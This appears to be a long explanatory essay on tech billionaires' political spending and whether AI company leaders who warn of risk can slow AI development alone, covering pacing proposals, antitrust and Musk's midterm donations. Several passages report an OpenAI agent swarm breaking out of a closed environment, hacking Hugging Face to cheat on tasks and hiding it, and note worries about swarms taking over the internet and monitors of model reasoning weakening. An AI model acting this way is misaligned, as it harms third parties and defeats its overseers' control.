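# The political influence of tech billionaires, and whether leaders who warn about AI risk can act on their warnings

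## The people, their companies and their warnings

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their owners and chief executives include some of the world's richest people. They pay for election campaigns, advise presidents, and run businesses whose investment now affects whole economies. Several have also warned, some for more than a decade, that AI could lead to catastrophe, and many add that no company can make the technology safer by slowing down alone. Critics reply that people with so much money and access could do much more than warn.

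On 29 September 2026 many of these people had lunch with President Donald Trump at the White House. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sat on Trump's right and Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, on his left. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also attended. Earlier that month Amodei had asked the leading companies to slow down, and Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also wanted time for safety measures to catch up. Trump had promised on the day of the lunch never to stifle the technology. The meeting produced a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Amodei signed it and told reporters that "the technology has very real risks", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have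 signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

Two weeks later, MPR News' *Elon Musk becomes biggest known donor in midterms for Republicans* (2026) reported that Musk had given more than $276 million since July. He had given the most to keep Trump's party in control of Congress, and he was also among those asking for restraint. Neither his donations nor his seat beside the President had produced a slowdown, and it is unclear whether he meant them to.

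Altman missed the lunch because he was presenting new products at OpenAI's developer conference. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports this alongside a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Umoh (2026) argues in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that a warning must at some point lead to a decision about what the company will do differently.

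Amodei's answer is "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In an interview on the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, he compared this to driving at 90 miles an hour in a car that could do 200 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). He said the car had been going 60 before, so in his analogy it is still speeding up.

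### Frontier companies and the risks they describe

A frontier company trains the most capable AI models. A model is a program that learns its abilities from enormous amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. Training a leading model takes data centres full of specialised chips. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta also trains its own models, and SpaceX became a frontier company in February 2026 when it bought xAI, Musk's AI company. Nvidia sells chips to frontier companies, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in young technology businesses. Neither is a frontier company, but both gain when frontier companies grow.

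These leaders use "AI risk" to cover several very different dangers. Talk of extinction comes from one of these, loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend and they cannot stop or correct it. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin argues that if models can build their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, they may come to exceed the people who train them, and that people will then by definition have lost the ability to impose their will. The conclusion does not quite follow, because company boards control engineers who know far more than the board members do. The argument also needs the premises that the system's aims differ from ours and that the usual checks fail against it.

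There is some small-scale evidence for those premises. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Martin, they did this to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had assigned them, and they concealed what they were doing. Such an incident is far from the end of humanity, and much of the disagreement among the people described here is about how far.

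Misuse is simpler because the model does what somebody asks. Martin's example is an Anthropic report on users in unnamed countries who tried to get Claude's help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. Economic disruption could happen even if the technology works as advertised and nobody misuses it. In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent.

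What a leader can do depends on the risk. A company can train its own model to refuse questions about pathogens without anyone's permission, but it cannot decide alone how fast the whole industry approaches self-improving systems or what happens to the labour market.

### Who they are and what they own

Eleven people come up again and again in arguments over AI and political power.

| Person | Owns or runs | Best-known warning or rejection | Main political role |
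|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla and SpaceX, which owns xAI | Called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 | Biggest known donor of the 2026 midterms; led the Department of Government Efficiency in 2025 |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival | Asked the Senate in 2023 to license powerful models; launched the Stargate data-centre project beside Trump in 2025 |
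| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president of OpenAI | Co-wrote a 2023 OpenAI post proposing international inspection of superintelligence projects | Major donor to Trump; signed the September accord for OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic | Called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026 | The industry's most prominent advocate of a slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis | Chair of Google DeepMind, chief scientist of Alphabet | Signed the 2023 extinction statement | Argues for international safety standards |
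| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet | Said in 2025 that the underlying risk was high, but that he trusted humanity to meet it | Signed the accord for Google |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Founder and chief executive of Meta | Called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" in 2017 | His company funds super PACs in state elections |
| Jensen Huang | Co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia | Plays down fears of runaway AI | Argues in Washington against limits on chip exports |
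| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Founders of Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* called the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a "category error" | Endorsed Trump in 2024; their firm funds the super PAC Leading the Future |
| David Sacks | Co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures | Accused Anthropic in 2025 of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation | Adviser to Trump on AI |

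Two of these posts changed recently. Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026 during a wider restructuring, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Sacks joined the government in 2025 as the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar". Trump was about to choose an AI czar by the time of the September lunch, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) noted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, though Basu still describes Sacks as a Trump adviser.

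Most of the eleven are billionaires, but Musk, the richest, has about 300 times as much as Altman. Forbes's September ranking put Musk at $908 billion, Zuckerberg at $212 billion and Huang at $199 billion, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск знову очолив список найбагатших американців за версією Forbes* (2026). Nine of the ten richest Americans in the ranking made their money in technology. Musk's fortune passed $1 trillion in October.

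Brockman's fortune of about $25.5 billion is mostly a stake in OpenAI. He is the richest resident of San Francisco and a "major Trump donor", according to a San Francisco Chronicle analysis that appears in La Vie Zine's *The richest person in San Francisco doesn’t work at Anthropic* (2026). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, draws a salary but holds no direct stake in the company, so a rise in its value does not directly make him richer. The research firm FutureSearch (2026) estimates his fortune at $3.4 billion, with a range from $2.8 billion to $7 billion, from investments such as the fusion company Helion.

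Amodei's wealth is newer. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each co-founder held about 240 million shares, worth $14 billion, in late October. Four weeks later the company listed on the stock market at $83 a share, and after the first day's trading each founder had more than $20 billion, as Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. These fortunes are on paper, and when the price fell from $97.17 to $88.91 on the second day, Amodei's holding lost about $2 billion in value.

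The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. They sold some of it in the offering and cannot sell more for a year. FutureSearch counts 3.4 million shares sold by each founder, for about $280 million before tax, which is roughly what Musk had given to Republican causes by mid-October. Amodei is far poorer than Musk, but he has the means to spend on politics at that scale.

Pichai is the clearest case of a hired executive. He rose through Google as an employee, and Bloomberg first counted him a billionaire in 2025 because of years of stock awards. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google and sit on Alphabet's board, are worth $278 billion and $256 billion respectively. Hassabis may be a billionaire. FutureSearch's central estimate of his wealth is $1.8 billion, but its range starts at $700 million. Andreessen has been on Forbes's list of billionaires for years.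 Horowitz and Sacks hold much of their wealth in private funds and companies, which outsiders can value only roughly.

### The warnings up to 2023

Musk warned first, writing on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Two months later, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called it "our biggest existential threat", likened building it to "summoning the demon", and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. In February 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*.

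Neither man ran an AI company at the time, which counts against the most cynical reading, that their warnings began as advertising. Their next step is harder to interpret, because they responded to their fear of the technology by setting up an organisation to build it. In December 2015 they founded OpenAI with Brockman and others, as a non-profit laboratory that would develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Amodei, who also feared the technology, worked there until he and six colleagues left to start another AI company, Anthropic, which they meant to put safety first.

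In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the most widely supported warning, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who ran the three leading laboratories at the time, all signed this warning about their own product. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, signed as well. Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Andreessen were not among the signatories on the day of publication.

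The sentence's brevity helped to gather signatures, but it meant leaving out who should act, what they should do and what it would be worth giving up. A chief executive could sign it and approve a larger training run the same day without contradicting it.

Huang, Andreessen and Sacks gave none of these warnings. They never shared the fear, so their actions are consistent with their beliefs, and it makes little sense to ask whether they can act on their warnings. The relevant question is whether their influence limits what everyone else can do, including governments and the executives who are worried.

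### The rules on political money

US federal law limits how much anyone may give directly to a federal candidate. For the 2026 elections, an individual could give each candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and general election. Corporations may not give to federal candidates at all. A donor who gave the maximum to one candidate in each of the 435 House and 35 Senate races would spend about $3.3 million, just over 1% of Musk's total.

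The rest of the money is legal because of a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The Court allowed limits on contributions, because a large gift to a politician may buy favours or appear to. It struck down limits on independent expenditure, which is money people spend on their own political messages without coordinating with a candidate. In January 2010, the Court extended that freedom to corporations and trade unions by five votes to four in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, reasoning that independent spending does not corrupt. Two months later, a federal appeals court concluded in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* that gifts to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt either, so the law may not cap them.

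The rulings led to the super PAC, a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. They rest on the premise that a politician owes nothing to someone who spends a fortune on his behalf without consulting him. Critics doubt this, and the separation is less strict than it sounds. In March 2024 the Federal Election Commission, which enforces these rules, decided that outside groups may plan door-to-door canvassing with a campaign.

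Super PACs must name their donors, though often weeks or months after the gift. Dark money groups, which are usually non-profit "social welfare" organisations or trade associations, can spend on politics without disclosing who funds them. Tax law forbids a social welfare organisation from making electoral politics its primary activity, which lawyers commonly read as limiting it to just under half of the organisation's spending. A dark money group can also give to a super PAC, whose filings then name the group but not the people who fund it. Published totals for any one donor are therefore minimum figures, which is why the word "known" matters in MPR News' description of Musk as the biggest known donor.

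## The claim that no single leader can slow AI down

The one-sentence statement of 2023 did not specify who should act. During 2026, several of its signatories said that AI development was moving too fast, or soon would be, and that companies and governments had to remedy this together.

### What the leaders said in 2026

Hassabis and Amodei shared a stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. Amodei also wanted more time but said he could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between himself and Hassabis, and that he was confident the two of them could work that out.

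In July employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at its launch, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later 1,386. Many were senior, including Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories feared that companies would soon automate AI research itself, and that capabilities would then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

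The letter's signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, which the world lacks. This request was narrower than a slowdown, since a government could grant it in full without any company delaying the training of its next model. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, the letter rests on three implicit claims: that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. Altman told an interviewer on the day of the letter that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

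On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) went further, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI watches for bad intentions partly by reading the reasoning its models write out as they work, and its tests suggest that this method is becoming less reliable.

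OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because Pachocki believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he does not say that greatly accelerating such research is "the right collective action". He promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and adds that broader interventions are required.

Amodei published his own essay on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest at the AI race. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the essay appeared at ten in the morning. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier". At seven that evening, Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. The same day, Fortune released an interview in which Altman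 said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. He had already told TIME in August that OpenAI was slowing down, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026).

Agreeing on a direction costs little. As Berkowitz noted, the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant and then do it.

### What Amodei proposes

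Amodei's plan is the most detailed of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have.

He thinks the 2023 proposals to pause or slow AI made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models at the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two developments in 2026 persuaded him that a slowdown would now be useful. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked it to attack. He worries that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. He believes a slowdown that gave researchers even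 one or two more years to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic commits to taking only the first of the plan's three steps on its own. That step gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models. This does not slow AI development by itself, but it lets outsiders check a promise to slow down, which gives rivals some reason to believe it.

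Amodei's second step requires his competitors' cooperation, because frontier companies in democratic countries would have to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will require government support.

The third step depends on governments, including China's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the agreements Amodei considers possible, from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei cites as precedent the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

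On 30 November, Amodei (2026) added to the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also described steps Anthropic was taking without any law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models.

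Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic stopped believing the last reason, "we would stop".

### The argument, premise by premise

None of these people sets out a formal argument that a leader is powerless alone. Its parts recur across their essays and comments, however, and together they run like this:

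1. If one company slows down, its rivals keep going.
2. The slower company then loses its influence over safety.
3. Only coordination that is binding, or that outsiders can verify, avoids this.
4. No leader can bring such coordination about.
5. So slowing down alone is futile, or even harmful.

The conclusion depends on premise 4, which is easy to overlook. If one company's slowdown could lead rivals or governments to follow, it would not be futile.

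The premise that rivals will keep going has the widest support. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Amodei applies the premise mainly to China, arguing that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Pachocki is less sure of the premise, since he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace".

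Amodei's version of the claim, unlike the bare premise, takes account of a company's lead. If trouble starts when a company slows by more than its lead, it can slow by less without being overtaken. He calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are, as Lotz quotes him, "rarely more than a few months apart". So on his account a leader can delay by weeks on its own, though he thinks a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, which is a good reason to want coordination but doesn't make the six weeks useless.

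**The slower company loses influence.** Pachocki says OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had first planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of advanced AI. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to protect it from other people's AI. A company that falls behind cannot supply that AI.

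In Amodei's version, a company influences its competitors by example. It shows that a safe practice is possible and they copy it, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits accept an offer from Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei says setting an example works better for the leading company, but concedes in a footnote that it works to some extent for others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that if a company can set an example from second place, the need for influence does not justify being first, especially since being first makes everyone else hurry.

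The spread of AI safety policies supports Mowshowitz here. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger models to stricter safeguards, in September 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of it. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Writing a policy is much easier than giving up a lead, so this is better evidence that rivals will copy a trailing company's ideas than that they will copy its sacrifices.

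**Only binding or verified coordination works.** Pachocki wants "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. In his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Zhao says pacing works only if it is international. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the same letter and wants laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. According to ABC News, Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

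Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives, doubts that voluntary measures are enough. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because a government can punish the bank. A METR evaluator can report a broken promise, but the company can carry on regardless. Karpf has a point about enforcement, though disclosure may matter more to a company whose customers and recruits chose it for its safety reputation.

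**No leader can bring about coordination.** Nobody quite asserts this, but Amodei comes closest in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree, and says that getting such institutions to act fast enough is nearly impossible. Yet he keeps writing proposals for them, and more than a thousand employees petitioned them in July, which suggests that he and the employees believe their efforts could help.

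No leader can guarantee coordination, but even a small chance of success would make trying worthwhile. The argument that trying is futile depends on the much stronger claim that no leader can make coordination more likely, and the events of September are evidence against it. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September. Altman called them a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow. By the end of the month, as Amodei points out, the White House accord had advocated similar steps for the whole industry. However, hosting evaluators slows a company down very little, and nobody has yet shown that rivals would match a six-month delay.

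So the leaders' beliefs do not imply that slowing down alone is futile. Amodei himself cannot hold that it is always futile, because he says Anthropic would stop if it thought safe AI was impossible. The leaders' statements do support the view that one company can slow down a little, at some disadvantage to itself, with an uncertain effect on the others.

### One's own company, rivals, governments and the outcome

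The question of whether a leader "can slow AI down" combines four questions: how much the leader can influence what their own company does, what its rivals do, what governments do, and whether advanced AI turns out well. A leader can have a great deal of influence over one of these and almost none over another.

Anthropic's delay shows that a leader can have a lot of control over his own company but very little over the final outcome. Amodei's company could put off pretraining for six weeks without asking anyone, and he said it would wait longer if necessary. He had less control over his rivals, who could also delay or use the time to catch up. He could propose a law, but Congress could ignore it. That summer the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance with open weights, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model,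 and when they are open anyone can download them and run the model, so a delay at Anthropic cannot take back the copies people already have.

A leader who is asked why he does not postpone his company's next model may say that others would build one anyway. The question is about his own company, but his answer is about the final outcome. If he is right, his delay would not be enough to make AI safe, though few decisions by one person are enough to settle anything on this scale. His answer does not show that he cannot delay or that a delay would do no good.

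Some dangers depend mostly on what a single company does. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have contained them properly without a treaty with China. Amodei also traces the danger largely to the decisions of AI's builders. He writes that whether they lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it and whether they are willing to hold it back. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a single company can do little. If the worst accident is likely to begin inside a leading company, that company's leader has more power over the outcome than almost anyone else.

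Mowshowitz doubts that care inside the companies will be enough. In his reading, Amodei believes operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standard, the "top" that it races to, "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a well-run company can still cause a disaster, so a leader can do less to make AI safe by building it well and has a stronger reason to build it slowly.

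### Sacks's reply: go ahead and slow down

David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March and now chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered on X late on 12 September. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the frontier, and that if they did not want superintelligence they could simply "agree not to build it", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that if they did not pace themselves voluntarily, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect the companies from competitors.

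*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), an article for the conservative site Townhall, applauded Sacks. He is right on the narrow point that companies don't need permission to delay training a model, and Altman conceded this within days. That point refutes any suggestion that a company must keep going until Congress acts.

Sacks doesn't address the first two premises, though. A company can be free to slow down and still achieve little by it, just as a country can achieve little by giving up its weapons alone. Sacks also promoted the argument that Saturday that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up, which is premise 1 applied to China. He was daring the companies to do something he thought would help a rival power, so his post makes more sense as a test of their sincerity than as advice.

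He also passes over antitrust too quickly. He recommends that two competitors "agree", but the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, was written to prevent competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Safety may not excuse such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. A court might be more lenient toward a pact about AI training, but no careful general counsel would rely on that. Altman's assurance that OpenAI can act without an exemption covers only what OpenAI does by itself.

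Sacks would rather leave discipline to the market and to product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do. He had made a similar case in August, when he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the second essay, he says that complying with an AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits, but that liability alone will not ensure safety. The case for adding regulation is clearest for the largest risks, because a company cannot pay damages greater than its worth. If killing a thousand people would already bankrupt it, liability gives it no further reason to avoid killing a million.

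By the end of November, Anthropic had met part of the dare by slowing down on its own for six weeks, but it was still asking for laws.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Karpf argues that Anthropic was winning the race it complained about, and that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay its stock-market listing. Karpf concludes that governments should set the pace of AI development and companies should have less say in it. Sacks distrusts the companies' motives just as much, but would let them set the pace.

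### Bessent's reply: China will not pause

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause four days before Amodei's essay appeared. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters".

Amodei also opposes a pause, partly for the reason Bessent gives. They disagree about whether a slowdown short of a pause would give up too much. Slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", Amodei argues in a passage quoted by ABC News, "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". He also thinks policy can lengthen the American lead, and he supports three bills that Mowshowitz lists, including a Chip Security bill. A longer lead would leave more room to slow down. Bessent's argument is a good one against a long unilateral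 pause, but it gives little reason to reject a short delay.

His second sentence is harder to defend, because a Chinese lead matters more than anything else only if the danger of losing control of AI is small by comparison. If that danger is large, an American company gains little by winning the race with a system it cannot control. Pachocki, who wants powerful AI for defence, still finds racing at all costs "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Both men weigh these two dangers but disagree about their size, and the incidents of 2026 are too small in scale to settle the disagreement.

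Still, Bessent's words are some of the best evidence for premise 4. The coordination Amodei wants needs the American government, and a senior member of that government had ruled out a pause in advance. The government was open to some coordination, and later that month the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei applauded. However, a hotline is useful after something has gone wrong and does not slow AI development.

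### Whether the leaders have tried to move governments

A government's refusal to act excuses a leader only if he could have done nothing to change it. Most citizens can truthfully say they could have done nothing, but the claim is less convincing from someone who dines with the President and can give hundreds of millions of dollars to campaigns.

Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who sponsored the state's law on frontier AI safety, said in September that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while they pay lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite, as quoted by Curi and colleagues. On this view, premise 4 has the causes backwards. Leaders say they have to race because there are no binding rules, but their industry's spending to prevent such rules is part of the reason none exist.

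The charge fits some leaders better than others. In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI without replacing their laws with a federal one. The Senate removed the measure from its budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Amodei now says any federal bill should mostly set minimum standards that states are free to exceed.

A better defence of the leaders as a group is that they disagree about what to do. Axios described AI moguls in the summer of 2026 "flooding Washington with competing blueprints", some of which would make AI safer by spreading it widely and others by containing it. When powerful people oppose one another, each can have a lot of influence and still fail to get what he wants. This shows that no leader can dictate policy, but not that his money makes no difference. It also gives leaders who agree a reason to work together, as four of them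 seemed ready to do on 12 September.

The argument that no single leader can slow AI down is weakest as a defense of Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay and was also the biggest known donor to Trump's party. He has not publicly said that he asked for binding safety rules in return. Until a donor of that size asks for such rules and is refused, Musk's failure to get them is weak evidence that he could not have.

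## Money in elections

Musk could trade a donation for AI safety rules only if the money changed something politicians care about. US law forbids paying people to vote, so donors try to influence elections less directly. Tech owners have used four methods, each with a different target.

Advertising tries to change voters' preferences. A super PAC buys television spots, leaflets and online video in the hope that people will switch candidates, or at least hear of one they didn't know. A turnout operation tries to change who votes by paying canvassers to knock on the doors of probable supporters and get them to the polls.

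The organisers of a super PAC can threaten legislators by raising a very large sum and letting it be known that they will spend it against anyone who sponsors a certain kind of bill. If legislators believe them, no one introduces the bill and the money goes unspent. Owning a media platform gives a donor some control over what people read every day. Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022 and renamed it X, and his employees write the software that chooses which posts users see. Federal filings put no value on this control, so every published total of his political spending omits it.

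The vote count shows when an advertising campaign has failed, but a successful threat is very hard to detect because nobody keeps a record of the bills that legislators decided not to write.

### Musk's spending

Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 election, mainly through his own super PAC, America PAC, according to LPE Project. America PAC sent canvassers to the swing states, where Musk also offered $1 million a day to registered voters who signed a petition. Trump won every swing state, but he also gained ground in almost every other state, including many that neither party contested, so it is hard to know how much Musk's spending contributed to the victory.

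Musk's next big effort, in the April 2025 election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, failed. The election would decide whether liberals kept their majority on the court. Musk and groups he funds spent more than $20 million to help the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel, and Musk flew in to give two voters cheques for $1 million each. Schimel lost by ten points. The following month Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending in future, but would spend again if he saw a reason.

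Elon Musk had given $445.6 million in the 2026 election cycle by 14 October 2026, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026). That is nearly three times as much as the next largest donor. He gave $216 million to America PAC, $168 million to the main super PAC for Senate Republicans and $30 million to the main one for House Republicans. *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (ABC News, 2026) reports that America PAC again built a large turnout operation, like the one it had run for Trump.

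Musk put more than $200 million into the Senate race in Texas. His candidate, the Republican attorney general Ken Paxton, lost to the Democrat James Talarico, even though Trump had carried the state by double digits two years earlier and no Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1988. In a Republican primary in Kentucky, Musk gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Nate Morris, who lost to Andy Barr.

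Paxton lost the Texas seat that Musk was trying to win, but he might have lost by more without Musk's money. Talarico raised $64 million in the third quarter against Paxton's $18 million, so Musk was partly making up for his candidate's weak fundraising. Donors tend to give most to candidates in trouble, who tend to lose, so the defeat doesn't prove that the money did nothing.

Published totals for Musk differ a good deal. The $276 million that ABC News reported in October covers only his gifts since July. On 13 October, *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (de Guzman, 2026) put his total for the whole cycle at roughly $366 million, about $80 million less than Mesa's figure for the next day. The gap may exist because the lower figure appeared just before a federal filing deadline and Mesa's includes money from United States of America Inc., a non-profit that Musk controls.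 Mesa's total leaves out tens of millions that Musk gave later or to organisations that do not report to the Federal Election Commission, and other tallies reach $474 million.

Donation totals can also easily include the same dollar twice. Musk gave $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, which passed the same amount to a group called Texas PAC. Adding up what the two groups received would count his $158 million as $316 million.

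These sums are small for Musk, who gave less than 0.05% of his fortune of about $1 trillion. The same proportion for a household worth $200,000 would be about $90. Losing may embarrass him, but it does not limit what he can spend on the next election.

### The AI industry's super PACs

Musk's donations supported a party. The AI industry's super PACs have a narrower purpose, which is to influence how governments regulate AI.

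The largest is Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that its organisers hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake had spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and critic of cryptocurrency, who lost his seat in 2024. It had also spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary. One of Leading the Future's two leaders is also a spokesman for Fairshake.

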